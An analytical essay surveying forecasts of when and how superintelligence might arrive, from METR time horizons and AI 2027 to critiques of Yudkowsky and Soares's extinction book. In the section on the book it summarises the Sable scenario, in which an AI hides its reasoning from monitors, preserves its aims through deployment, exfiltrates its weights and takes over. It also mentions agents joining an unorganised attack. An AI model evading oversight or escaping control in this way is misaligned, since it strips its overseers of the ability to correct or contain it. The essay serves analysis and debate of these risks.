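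Cotra assumed that from 2025 the largest training budget would double about every two years, and that better hardware and better algorithms would each halve the cost about every two and a half years. Together, these trends make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* recounts that her median date was about 2050, and that she moved it to about 2040 in a 2022 update. She did so partly because she had lowered the bar to an AI that could automate AI research, and partly because she had come to think that training with quick feedback might be enough.

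The assumed growth now looks much too slow. At 2.5-fold a year, effective compute takes about 25 years to grow ten billion-fold, but at the tenfold rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, it takes only ten. The comparison with biology is less certain, because evolution and engineers may need very different amounts of computation to produce the same ability. The training run for Grok 4 used about 500 times the lifetime figure without producing a transformative AI. Cotra had given that anchor only about 5 per cent of the weight, so this counts only slightly against her forecast, but it shows that a brain's computation alone is a poor basis for a forecast.

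Biological anchors also left out the help that AI gives to AI research. Tom Davidson added it in 2023. He predicted that AI would go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

### Extending the time horizon

Since 2025 most short forecasts have started from METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) tested 13 leading models on 170 software and research tasks, and estimated each task's length as the time it takes a skilled person new to the project. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve to its chance of success against task length. The 50 per cent horizon is the length at which that curve crosses 50 per cent, according to METR's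 *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. With a revised set of tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and several later estimates are close to four months. In March 2026 METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and measured a horizon of at least 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, which is about 3.4 doublings from 16 hours.

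| Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours | Month-long tasks, counting from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months | 13.5 months | Around the end of April 2027 |
| 7 months | 24 months | March 2028 |

The trend has held so far. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, describes METR's update of 20 November, in which recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time is now about 3.6 months. At that rate, models would go from 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra, to a working month around April 2027, after two doublings.

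A model with a month-long horizon at 50 per cent still fails half the time on tasks of that length. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that such a low bar does not measure reliability, which he considers the main problem with these systems. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. That gap is 3.4 doublings, as many as the step from 16 hours to a working month.

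The gap was smaller for Mythos Preview, whose 80 per cent horizon Naam gives as four hours, a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours. Making tasks four times shorter improved the odds of success from even to four to one. If the odds keep improving in proportion, a 99 per cent success rate, or odds of 99 to one, requires tasks 99 times shorter than 16 hours, or about ten minutes. Raising the 99 per cent horizon to 16 hours would then take 6.6 doublings, or more than two years at four months each. This extrapolates far beyond the data, and Marcus points out that nobody has published measurements at 95 or 99 per cent.

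The starting point is uncertain too. With the tasks it had in spring 2026, METR considered figures above 16 hours unreliable. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the other times. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, which is more than the extrapolation has to cover. The November update added much longer tasks, which should help.

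### Horizons outside the test

Time horizons also depend on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, the horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. The two horizons differ by a factor of 40 to 60, or more than five doublings. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, though often with weaker data.

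Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too artificial to be strong evidence about automation. A program can score all of them, they involve no other agents, and few penalize mistakes or limit the resources an AI may use. He also objects that METR took its human times from a small and biased sample of people. These are good reasons to distrust the absolute number of hours but weaker reasons to distrust the trend, because a constant error cancels out when we compare one model's horizon with another's.

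OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check on the trend in real work. It reports that the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. If the typical lengths are taken to be three and six hours, fitting the kind of curve METR uses gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, which is not far from METR's trend.

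The same fit gives an 80 per cent horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 17 minutes in October, which is hardly any growth. The fit is crude because each curve has only two points, and researchers may have given the agents harder tasks as the year went on. But it suggests how Naam can find very slow progress at OpenAI while METR finds rapid progress. The agents have become much more likely to finish a long task, but they still fail a sizeable share of short ones.

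Even a perfectly measured time horizon can't extend to superintelligence in the strict sense, because METR rates tasks by how long they take a person, and nobody can time a person doing something that no person can do. An AI that reliably finished month-long programming tasks might be no better at programming than a good employee. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January revision, uses the faster trend to suggest a median of three years to AGI. It forecasts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. Like most such forecasts, it leaves the step beyond AGI to a separate argument.

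### AI 2027 as a chain of milestones

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, supplies that argument. It combines a detailed story with numerical forecasts of when AI would reach a series of milestones. The individual details of the story were always unlikely to come true. In a 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance to the particular goals that the AIs adopt in the story.

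In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and makes research on AI algorithms go five times as fast as it would with people alone. A superhuman AI researcher follows in August, raising the speedup to 25 times, and a "superintelligent AI researcher" raises it to 250 times in November. A general superintelligence arrives by about the end of the year, with a speedup of roughly 2,000 times.

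The forecasters got these intervals by first estimating how long each step would take people working without AI, with medians of about 4, 19 and 95 years. They then divided those times by a multiplier for research speed, which rises as AI improves. If the multiplier rises smoothly between milestones, the steps take about five months, three and a half months and two months, so 118 years of ordinary research would take less than a year. If every multiplier were a third as large, the three steps would take about two and a half years. Nobody has observed research running 25 times as fast, let alone 2,000 times, so the short takeoff depends mostly on guesses about the multipliers.

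The date of the first milestone came partly from METR's time horizon. One version of the forecast assumed that the horizon would keep doubling at the same rate, and another that each doubling would take about 10 per cent less time than the last. A physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of this model in June 2025. One of its main objections was that the second version hardly depends on how capable AI is at the start.

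If the length of task an AI can complete first doubles in four months, and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4 ÷ 0.1, or 40 months, whatever the starting length. An AI that starts with one-hour tasks reaches month-long tasks in about 22 months, and one that starts with one-minute tasks takes about 30. With constant four-month doublings, they would take about 30 and 53 months. Under the shrinking doublings, a sixtyfold error in the starting length therefore moves the date by only about eight months. The date depends mainly on the assumed curve, and titotal thought the case for that curve was poor.

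Titotal wanted a model to have either a strong conceptual justification or a record of matching existing data, and thought the AI 2027 timelines model had neither. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that the forecasters never told people to trust the model completely and that they use other evidence themselves. They also changed parts of the model. Titotal declined to offer an alternative, arguing that precise dates would only encourage overconfidence, and recommended plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Mowshowitz's *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* treats the exchange as peer review working as it should. The criticism of the curve seems right, but it doesn't show that the dates were too early, since a bad model can be wrong in either direction.

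### Later, then earlier again

At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model. The new model's forecast for the full automation of coding was three to five years later than the old one's, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. An early check against events seemed to support the change. The group's own estimate, given in a comment exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, was that events were moving at about 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. AI's help with research was only 17 per cent of what the scenario predicted for that time. AI companies' revenue was at 80 per cent of the prediction and later rose above it.

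In August 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier and became somewhat more confident in them, because the model and the evidence had improved. Kokotajlo gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029, while Lifland's median was about 2030.

METR's report on Anthropic changed this within a week. From it, Lifland and colleagues infer that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Their figure counts 80 per cent of the extra pace in METR's measured ratio of 1.9. By that measure, AI progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the group's, the chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 in November was less than 4 per cent. The group had revised its estimate of this acceleration downwards a year earlier, and this was the quantity that surprised them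 most.

In their update of 10 November, all the forecasters in the group expect SAR in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) arrives before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The group used several methods to estimate the SAR date.

| Method | What it extends | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent progress in choosing and interpreting experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
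| Labour uplift | Staff's own estimates of their gain in productivity, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The growing gain in research speed from each point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Software progress that feeds on itself | Sometime in 2027 |
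| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated histories that match an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 | Median February 2027 |

The *research taste* method assumes that AI already does much of the coding and that people are still needed mainly because they choose better experiments. The group estimates how fast AI's taste has improved along with general progress, then extends that trend to the level of the best human researchers, without assuming that progress will speed up further. The resulting date is July or September, depending on how the group treats uncertainty about the inputs. The method's weakness is that taste is very hard to measure. In METR's November update, AIs designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

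For *labour uplift*, the group extends the trend in productivity gains reported by Anthropic's staff, which had reached about twelvefold. It says that an exponential curve may be too conservative here and that the self-reports may be too high. An OpenAI survey offers some evidence for the second concern. Researchers there were asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. That answer would make sense if the agents raised output by about two thirds. If they made each person twelve times as productive, a team could lose more than 90 per cent of its people and still produce as much as the full team would without agents. The gap is large, though people answer such questions loosely and the two figures come from different companies.

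The *automation levels* show how much the forecast date depends on the shape of the curve. The share of research that Claude leads rose from 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. If it keeps rising by 25 points every six months, it will reach 100 per cent in early 2028. If it instead follows an S-shaped curve through the same two figures, it will pass 99 per cent in June 2027. The group's own date lies between these two dates. A SAR would also have to do more than lead tasks under human supervision.

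The group gets July or December 2027 from *uplift per index point* by extending the rate at which AI has become more useful for research with each further point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gets December by taking the staff's reports as accurate, and July by assuming that AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier, so that the whole speed-up happened in twelve months. Davidson's toy model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if software progress can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, which is the main point in dispute about an intelligence explosion.

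The last method runs the AI Futures Model many times with different settings and keeps only the runs that reach an acceleration of 1.7 by November 2026. Half of those runs reach SAR by February 2027. In the typical run that is kept, AI's research taste already matches a median human researcher's in September 2026. If the runs must also show an acceleration of only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates move later, because AI's help must then have been growing more slowly than in most of the runs kept before.

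Filtering works badly when the model itself is wrong. Under 4 per cent of Kokotajlo's runs passed the test, and those runs are fast, but possibly for the wrong reasons. The observation may also be wrong. Someone might fully trust the original 4 per cent, and think METR would report such a figure 60 per cent of the time if it were true and 5 per cent of the time if it weren't. After seeing the report, they should give the figure only a one-in-three chance of being true. The group trusted its model less than that and cites other evidence besides METR's report. It still hasn't settled why the model failed, and calls its analysis of the question highly preliminary.

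Nearly all of the six dates rely on Anthropic's progress or on METR's reading of it, so they agree more closely than independent forecasts would. Mowshowitz thinks much of this update should have happened months earlier, based on what the companies had already said about their internal pace. He warns that small changes in an exponential can make a date much earlier or later.

### Letting the acceleration compound

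Cotra published her own extrapolation on 6 November, the day after METR's report. She based it on the doubled pace of progress and her estimate that AI has made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. If better models keep increasing that gain, she says, the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year" (quoted in Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026).

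The word "naively" matters here. Suppose that the gain in labour starts at twelvefold and doubles every three months, and that research speeds up with its square root, as in Cotra's simple model. Work on algorithms would then go about 3.5, 4.9, 6.9 and 9.8 times as fast in the four quarters of the year, producing a little over six years of ordinary progress. If algorithms ordinarily improve threefold a year and hardware contributes 3.75-fold, effective compute would grow about 3,700-fold over the year. That is roughly three and a half years of overall progress at the old pace, without allowing for ideas getting harder to find. This would be extraordinary for a single year, but reaching extreme superintelligence would require either even faster growth in the labour gain or very large gains in capability from modest further progress. Cotra has called for far more and better evidence.

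More than twenty researchers signed a more cautious paper of September 2026, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they think some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects lasting months. Three months of work is about 500 hours, which is 3.6 doublings from a 40-hour horizon in September 2026. Reaching that by mid-2028 requires a doubling about every six months. This is slower than METR's recent trend, so the date leaves some room for a slowdown or for a higher required success rate. The forecast covers only the automation of research projects, and the researchers would need a further argument to date superintelligence.

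### Methods that give decades

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize and a former Epoch AI researcher, wrote *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* in 2025. His median date for the full automation of remote work was about 2045. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that spring, he and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu looked at how much extra compute each major new ability had taken. In roughly a decade, the compute used in the largest training runs had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude, and AI had gained about three such abilities: playing difficult games, using language, and reasoning. That is about one new ability for every thousandfold increase in compute.

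If AI still lacks several abilities that each need a thousandfold more compute, the date depends on how fast compute can grow. At fivefold a year, a thousandfold increase takes a little over four years. Once companies can't raise their spending and only hardware improves, at perhaps 1.4-fold a year, it takes about twenty. Two missing abilities might therefore take under nine years or forty. Erdil also doubts that AI researchers could make up for a shortage of compute by thinking harder, because their ideas need experiments.

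Counting abilities this way is rather arbitrary, since someone could list ten new abilities over the same period, or only one, and get a very different date. Erdil also made his case before AIs could complete week-long software tasks, and staying on course over a long task was one of the abilities he thought they lacked. His argument about spending has held up better, since the leading companies can't keep increasing their share of the world's chips for long.

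In his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam directly estimates the strength of the feedback loop in which AI improves AI, and concludes that it would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In the simplest such loop, each unit of progress causes a further fraction *g* of a unit, so the total is 1 + *g* + *g*² + …, or 1 ÷ (1 − *g*). Naam's estimate corresponds to a *g* of 0.1 to 0.2, at which AI's help would raise progress by only 11 to 25 per cent, however long the loop continued.

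An acceleration of 1.7 requires *g* to be about 0.4 in the same formula, so the loop would have to be less than two and a half times as strong to sustain itself. If METR is right, Naam's September estimate was probably too low, though the loop would still not be strong enough. This calculation assumes that *g* stays fixed, but Cotra and the AI Futures Project expect it to rise as AI gets better at research. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing so too.

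*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, starts from the history of technology instead of AI's recent progress. It distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them, and argues that each stage has its own limits. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because their owners first had to rebuild them around electric motors. Hospitals, courts and banks have to show that a new system is safe before they rely on it, and much practical knowledge comes only from using a system in the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

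That gives no date for superintelligence, a concept they consider a poor guide to what AI will do. It also doesn't address the strongest argument for the fast forecasts, which is that a company that builds AI can use its models for research before hospitals or courts adopt them. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, up 62 per cent in one month. If AI research needs little from the outside world, slow adoption elsewhere may not delay it much.

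### Where fast and slow forecasts part

The most important disagreement is about judgement. Reinforcement learning has worked best where a program can check the answer, and a program can't check whether a research direction is a good choice. METR's November update also tested models on scoring philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on their own at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one.

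The AI Futures Project's taste method is sensitive to the assumed rate of improvement. It extends a straight line, so halving the rate doubles the time remaining. At the group's rate, SAR would arrive eight to ten months after November 2026. At half that rate it would arrive between March and July 2028, and at a tenth of it between mid-2033 and early 2035. Nobody has measured taste well enough to rule out the slower rates, and METR's results on judgement give some reason to take them seriously.

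Forecasters also disagree about how much extra AI labour can achieve without a matching increase in chips. Erdil thinks experiments limit progress, while *AI 2027* requires research to run hundreds of times faster within months, which is too little time for companies to build many new data centres. METR's estimate supports the faster view for the first doubling of research speed. It is much weaker evidence for a further tenfold or hundredfold increase, because a laboratory can use up any slack in its compute.

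This second question matters most for dates beyond SAR. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, Lifland's median run took five years to get from full automation of coding to superintelligence. His own median was two years, after he weighed considerations outside the model.

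## What arguments for extinction say about when and how

Lifland and his colleagues give a date or a probability for each milestone on the way to superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, give neither in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), the best-known argument that superintelligence would kill everyone. They explain why they won't name a date, but they write much less about how a superintelligence would come about, and several reviewers have criticised them for that.

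### The thesis and its conditions

Yudkowsky and Soares make the conditional claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. They describe such a machine both as exceeding every human at almost every mental task and as smarter than humanity collectively. The first description is roughly the bar that Morris and colleagues set, while the second is a higher bar than even the strict sense of superintelligence.

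In passages of the introduction quoted in Mowshowitz's *Book Review*, they separate "easy calls" about the future from hard ones. If the laws of physics allow something, it is fairly easy to predict that somebody will eventually build it, but very hard to predict when. They admit they don't know whether humanity has ten years left, but they think it is an easy call to predict what happens to everyone if superintelligence arrives "anytime soon". Mowshowitz compares this with chess, where you can know that a much stronger player will beat you without knowing the moves.

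The thesis depends on date and route more than it seems to, because it includes the words "current techniques" and "anytime soon". It wouldn't cover a superintelligence built in 2070 by a method its engineers understood thoroughly. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a review by a former colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, makes a related distinction between claiming that building superintelligence in a world like today's would kill everyone and predicting that everyone will die. These differ because the world may have changed a lot by the time superintelligence is built. The reviewer thinks they are making the first claim and are "agnostic on timelines".

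Arguments for extinction do give reasons to expect superintelligence eventually. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) lists three: some company leaders plan to build it and would profit from it, AI could automate AI research, and nothing in physics keeps silicon minds below biological ones. Only the companies' plans are tied to the present. The point about physics was just as true in 1950, so it gives no reason to expect superintelligence in 2030 rather than 2130.

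Yudkowsky has been less guarded elsewhere. According to Kraus, he once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 per cent chance of dying at the hands of AI. That forecast implies a deadline, because AI would have to kill Roose before anything else did. A man of about forty has roughly a 0.3 per cent chance of dying from other causes in any given year. Taken literally, the remaining 0.5 per cent would cover only about two years of that risk. Yudkowsky surely wasn't doing that sum, but nobody could give such a figure while thinking that superintelligence might well be a century away.

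### What the book says about self-improvement

The main passage on recursive self-improvement is about eight sentences on page 27, in the first chapter. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the path to disaster "may" go through an AI smart enough to help build smarter AIs. They would then expect an intelligence explosion, which would eventually run into physical limits. They compare it to a supernova, which isn't infinitely hot but is hot enough to vaporize planets. They say they don't know how smart the first AI in the chain has to be. It might have to be smarter than a human, or many less intelligent AIs running for a long time might be enough.

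That describes a route but gives little argument for it. It doesn't address whether ideas get harder to find or whether researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, and the answers decide whether an intelligence explosion would happen.

Yudkowsky and Soares's policy proposals reveal a bit more about what they believe. They want international inspectors to monitor anyone who has more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024. Eight Nvidia H100s in realistic use perform about 10²³ operations a year, so they would need around 5,000 years to repeat the training run for Grok 4. A limit that low makes sense only if better algorithms might greatly reduce the computation required. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would close a 5,000-fold gap in about eight years. Yudkowsky and Soares also want to ban publishing research into more efficient AI, which fits this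 reading. They give a simpler reason for the limit, which is that nobody knows how much computing power would be fatal, so it is safest to set the threshold low.

### The story of Sable

Chapters 7 to 9 tell a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes its developer's control and takes over the world. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten describes how it begins. Sable uses a new "parallel scaling technique", which makes it much smarter when it runs on more chips. Its developer runs it on all the company's chips for 16 hours to solve hard mathematical problems. During the run, Sable works out how to think about forbidden subjects without its monitors noticing, and it arranges for its new aims to survive in the weaker version that the company sells. Some copies of that version steal Sable's parameters and set up an unmonitored copy of Sable on rented computers.

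Sable then releases a disease that causes cancer. Desperate for cures, people give Sable enormous computing power. It then works out how to improve itself without changing its own aims, and becomes a full superintelligence. Mowshowitz points out that this intelligence explosion comes well after humans have lost control. That is nearly the reverse of I. J. Good's order. The story does depend on a sudden jump in ability at the start, which comes from the parallel scaling technique.

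Alexander recommends the book to general readers but dislikes this device. He calls it a deus ex machina, an extra assumption that turns a story of many AIs gradually improving over years into one where a single AI suddenly becomes dangerous. He argues that if Yudkowsky and Soares think such a technique is likely, it is their main disagreement with everyone else, and they should have spent more time defending it. If they don't think it is likely, he can't see why they included it.

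Mowshowitz is more forgiving. He says most of the details don't matter, because Sable tries many tactics and needs only one to work. He says the near-future setting just makes the story easier to tell. He also sees early signs of parallel scaling in real products such as Google DeepMind's Deep Think. But he says a critic could fairly challenge three steps: Sable's copies all work together, it gets well ahead of other AIs, and people never mount a coordinated response.

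He is right about tactics such as the disease, which the writers could replace. The sudden jump is much harder to replace, because without it the developer would probably see weaker versions of Sable misbehave first and have a chance to react. One of Mowshowitz's three steps became easier to believe in 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face that nobody had organised. The step in which Sable leaves its rivals behind looks less likely, because leading companies have usually caught up with one another quickly.

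### What the online supplement adds

Yudkowsky and Soares defend their refusal to give a date in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of their online supplement of questions and answers. They point out that when the physicist Leo Szilard warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, he couldn't have said that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years, though that would have been useful. They also cite failed forecasts. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July. On Metaculus, the expected date for general AI moved from 2049 to 2037 to 2033 between 2021 and 2023.

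The Metaculus example is now weaker than the others. In July 2026, forecasters there expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032. If this is the same question, its date, which had moved 16 years in two, moved by only about a year in the next three. The main point still holds, because the earlier shift clearly shows that the forecast was not reliable. *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?* says that no known barrier in principle rules out a breakthrough tomorrow, but that it might also be a decade away.

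They discuss the route in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* and answer "Probably". Their argument rests on threshold effects, in which a small change in a quantity causes a very different result. In a nuclear reactor where each neutron leads to 0.99 new ones, a single neutron produces about 100 in total before the reaction dies out. At 1.01, the number grows about 21,000-fold in a thousand generations and keeps growing. They think human brains crossed such a threshold as they grew larger than chimpanzee brains. Yudkowsky used the same precedent in his debate with Hanson.

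The reactor shows that a smooth increase can lead to a runaway process, but it doesn't show that the process will be fast. A thousand generations of neutrons can pass in a fraction of a second, whereas a new generation of AI models takes months. In Eth and Davidson's simple model, progress looks similar for years whether returns to research are just above or just below the threshold of 1.

The comparison with chimpanzees has a problem too. The supplement itself includes an unofficial estimate that OpenAI's models grew a thousandfold in four years, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That equals five or six increases the size of the one from chimpanzee to human brains, and none of them clearly produced a comparable gap in ability. Yudkowsky and Soares might reply that some other ingredient is still missing, such as long-term memory, and that the jump in ability will come once a laboratory finds it. They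 accept that the jump might instead take a new design and a decade of research.

After making this case, they say the thesis doesn't depend on it. The thesis only requires that AIs keep getting better, at whatever speed, until they surpass people. In their view, the possibility of a fast takeoff matters because it gives people a reason to act early.

Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Introduction* that they wrote the book to stand on its own and cover the whole core argument, so readers may reasonably judge it without these pages.

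### What the critics say is missing

The magazine editor Clara Collier criticizes the book in *More Was Possible*, published in *Asterisk* the month the book came out. She says that fast takeoff "gets two sentences in the introduction" although the argument depends on it. It depends on fast takeoff because the book later claims that humanity gets only one real attempt at making a superintelligence safe. She argues that this can be true only if the superintelligence is so different from earlier AIs that studying them teaches developers little about it. If AIs instead improve continuously, even quite fast, developers can learn from each one before they build the next. Yudkowsky denies that his arguments need a fast takeoff.

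The count of two sentences is unfair to the book, because the passage on page 27 is longer and comes after the introduction. An earlier version of the review was even less accurate. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply on LessWrong, quotes that version as making the same complaint about an "intelligence explosion", which page 27 describes. In a comment under the reply, Collier agreed that she had chosen the most extreme wording and that it wasn't accurate, but she stood by the narrower claim that the book's scenario makes sense only if there is a radical discontinuity between the first AGI and the systems before it.

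The three ideas are easy to confuse. An intelligence explosion is a cause of progress, a fast takeoff is a speed, and a discontinuity is a large step from one system to the next. Sable's first jump is a discontinuity without an intelligence explosion. *AI 2027* has a fast takeoff but passes through several milestones on the way. With returns to research only slightly above 1, an intelligence explosion could take many years.

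Collier's narrower claim fits the text well. Sable's sudden jump is a discontinuity, and Yudkowsky and Soares give little reason in the book to expect one. Kraus reached much the same view in *Lawfare* three months later, writing that they don't make clear why there should be a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones too powerful to stop.

The break matters to two of the three questions he considers unsettled. One is how hard it is to give a superintelligence the right aims, a problem known as alignment. Kraus thinks developers could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that methods tested on harmless AIs may fail on the first dangerous one. They compare relying on such methods to testing a spacecraft on Earth and expecting it to survive near Mars. Kraus's proposal looks more promising if there is no sudden break.

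His second question, whether a hostile superintelligence would defeat humanity, has less to do with how it arises. He argues that intelligence isn't the same as power, and that better security at AI companies and biology laboratories, or cheap AIs that watch the powerful ones, would put more obstacles in its way.

The remaining question is what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. In the story, Sable can already solve the Riemann hypothesis when its training ends, yet its makers do no serious safety testing, governments have no meaningful rules for AI, and intelligence agencies blame human hackers for its attacks. Kraus finds this implausible in a world with AI that advanced. Mowshowitz expects that many people would suspect something, but that their suspicion wouldn't change the outcome much. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point to leaded petrol, which people kept using for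 a long time despite clear warnings.

The real proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives Kraus some support, because the world had changed while AI improved. When Alpöge and Claude produced the proof in November 2026, METR had just spent weeks inside the company that made the model, and people were arguing intensely in public about the dangers. It is unclear whether the world had changed enough to prevent a disaster.

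### Complaints on the Effective Altruism Forum

Oscar Davies, in *Yudkowsky and Soares’ Book Is Empty*, goes further than Collier and says the book contains no argument that machines will become intelligent. As he reads them, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody understands intelligence and that current AIs are shallower than a twelve-year-old, but still insist that smart machines are coming. He says they respond to every difficulty by claiming that researchers or the AIs will solve it. Davies thinks AI only finds correlations in data and reproduces the most frequent ones, and he sees no evidence that innovation works like that.

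His complaint about the missing explanation is partly fair. "Researchers are good at overcoming obstacles" is a reason to expect progress, but we can't infer from it which obstacles remain or how long it will take to overcome them. He is wrong that there is no argument, however, because the three reasons Kraus lists are arguments, though rather general ones. His own view of AI also now looks wrong, since it is hard to see how a system that only repeated frequent combinations could have made new advances on the Riemann hypothesis.

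Another reviewer on the forum complained that the book's thesis is about current techniques, but the book barely explains them. That reviewer was mainly criticizing the claim that AIs will develop alien preferences, so the complaint is more about alignment than about the route to superintelligence.

Commenters on Davies's review disagreed about whether he had attacked a straw man. One pointed out that the book is about what happens *if* anyone builds a superintelligence, and that it would be ironic for a book against building one to explain how. Another replied that a worldwide ban makes sense only if superintelligence is likely and fairly near, so the book can't treat the date as a side issue. The same commenter said that in 2022, when Metaculus users expected AGI in the 2040s or 2050s, Yudkowsky had harshly criticised them for being too slow to bring the date forward.

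Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten offers a defence that doesn't depend on a date. Sceptics often assume several delays in a row: one until AI is smarter than people, another until it spreads through the economy, and a third until it becomes more powerful than humanity. Alexander says it is hard to choose probabilities for these delays that put the chance of the whole disaster happening within a decade below 5 or 10 per cent. To use invented numbers, if each delay independently has a 40 per cent chance of lasting less than three years, the chance that all three do is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 per cent. In that case, the danger would arrive within nine years. This supports taking an early date seriously, but it falls far short of the confidence of the book's title. Alexander puts his own probability of an AI catastrophe below 25 per cent.

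### Earlier essays and public statements

Yudkowsky's refusal to give dates predates the book. In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, he describes an experiment in which smoke seeped into a waiting room. Three quarters of the people who were alone reported it, but only one in ten did when two actors beside them ignored it. He argues that a fire alarm mainly makes it socially acceptable to react, and that nothing will do this for AGI. He also argues that experts may think AGI is decades away until shortly before it arrives, and gives the example of Enrico Fermi, who was 90 per cent sure that a nuclear chain reaction was impossible three years before he built the first reactor.

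Yudkowsky's argument is therefore about timing, but he concludes that nobody will know in advance when AGI will arrive. He doesn't claim that it is near, and he proposes no route to it. The reaction to METR's report in November 2026 is slight evidence against him, because the AI Futures Project changed its forecast dates within a week, though those forecasters were already worried and he was writing about everyone else.

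*AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's list of 43 reasons to expect disaster, contains no date either, but it does contain assumptions about how superintelligence would arrive. He cites AlphaZero, which surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, to argue that neither human ability nor the speed of human learning limits AI. He also says that fast gains in capability seem likely, and that many safety problems would then appear at about the same time. AlphaZero, like other examples from games, is weaker evidence about medicine or politics.

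Public statements are shorter and leave out more. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a 22-word sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei. The statement gives no date or route and doesn't mention superintelligence. These omissions helped people who disagreed about all three to sign it, but they also mean that the signatures aren't evidence for any particular forecast.

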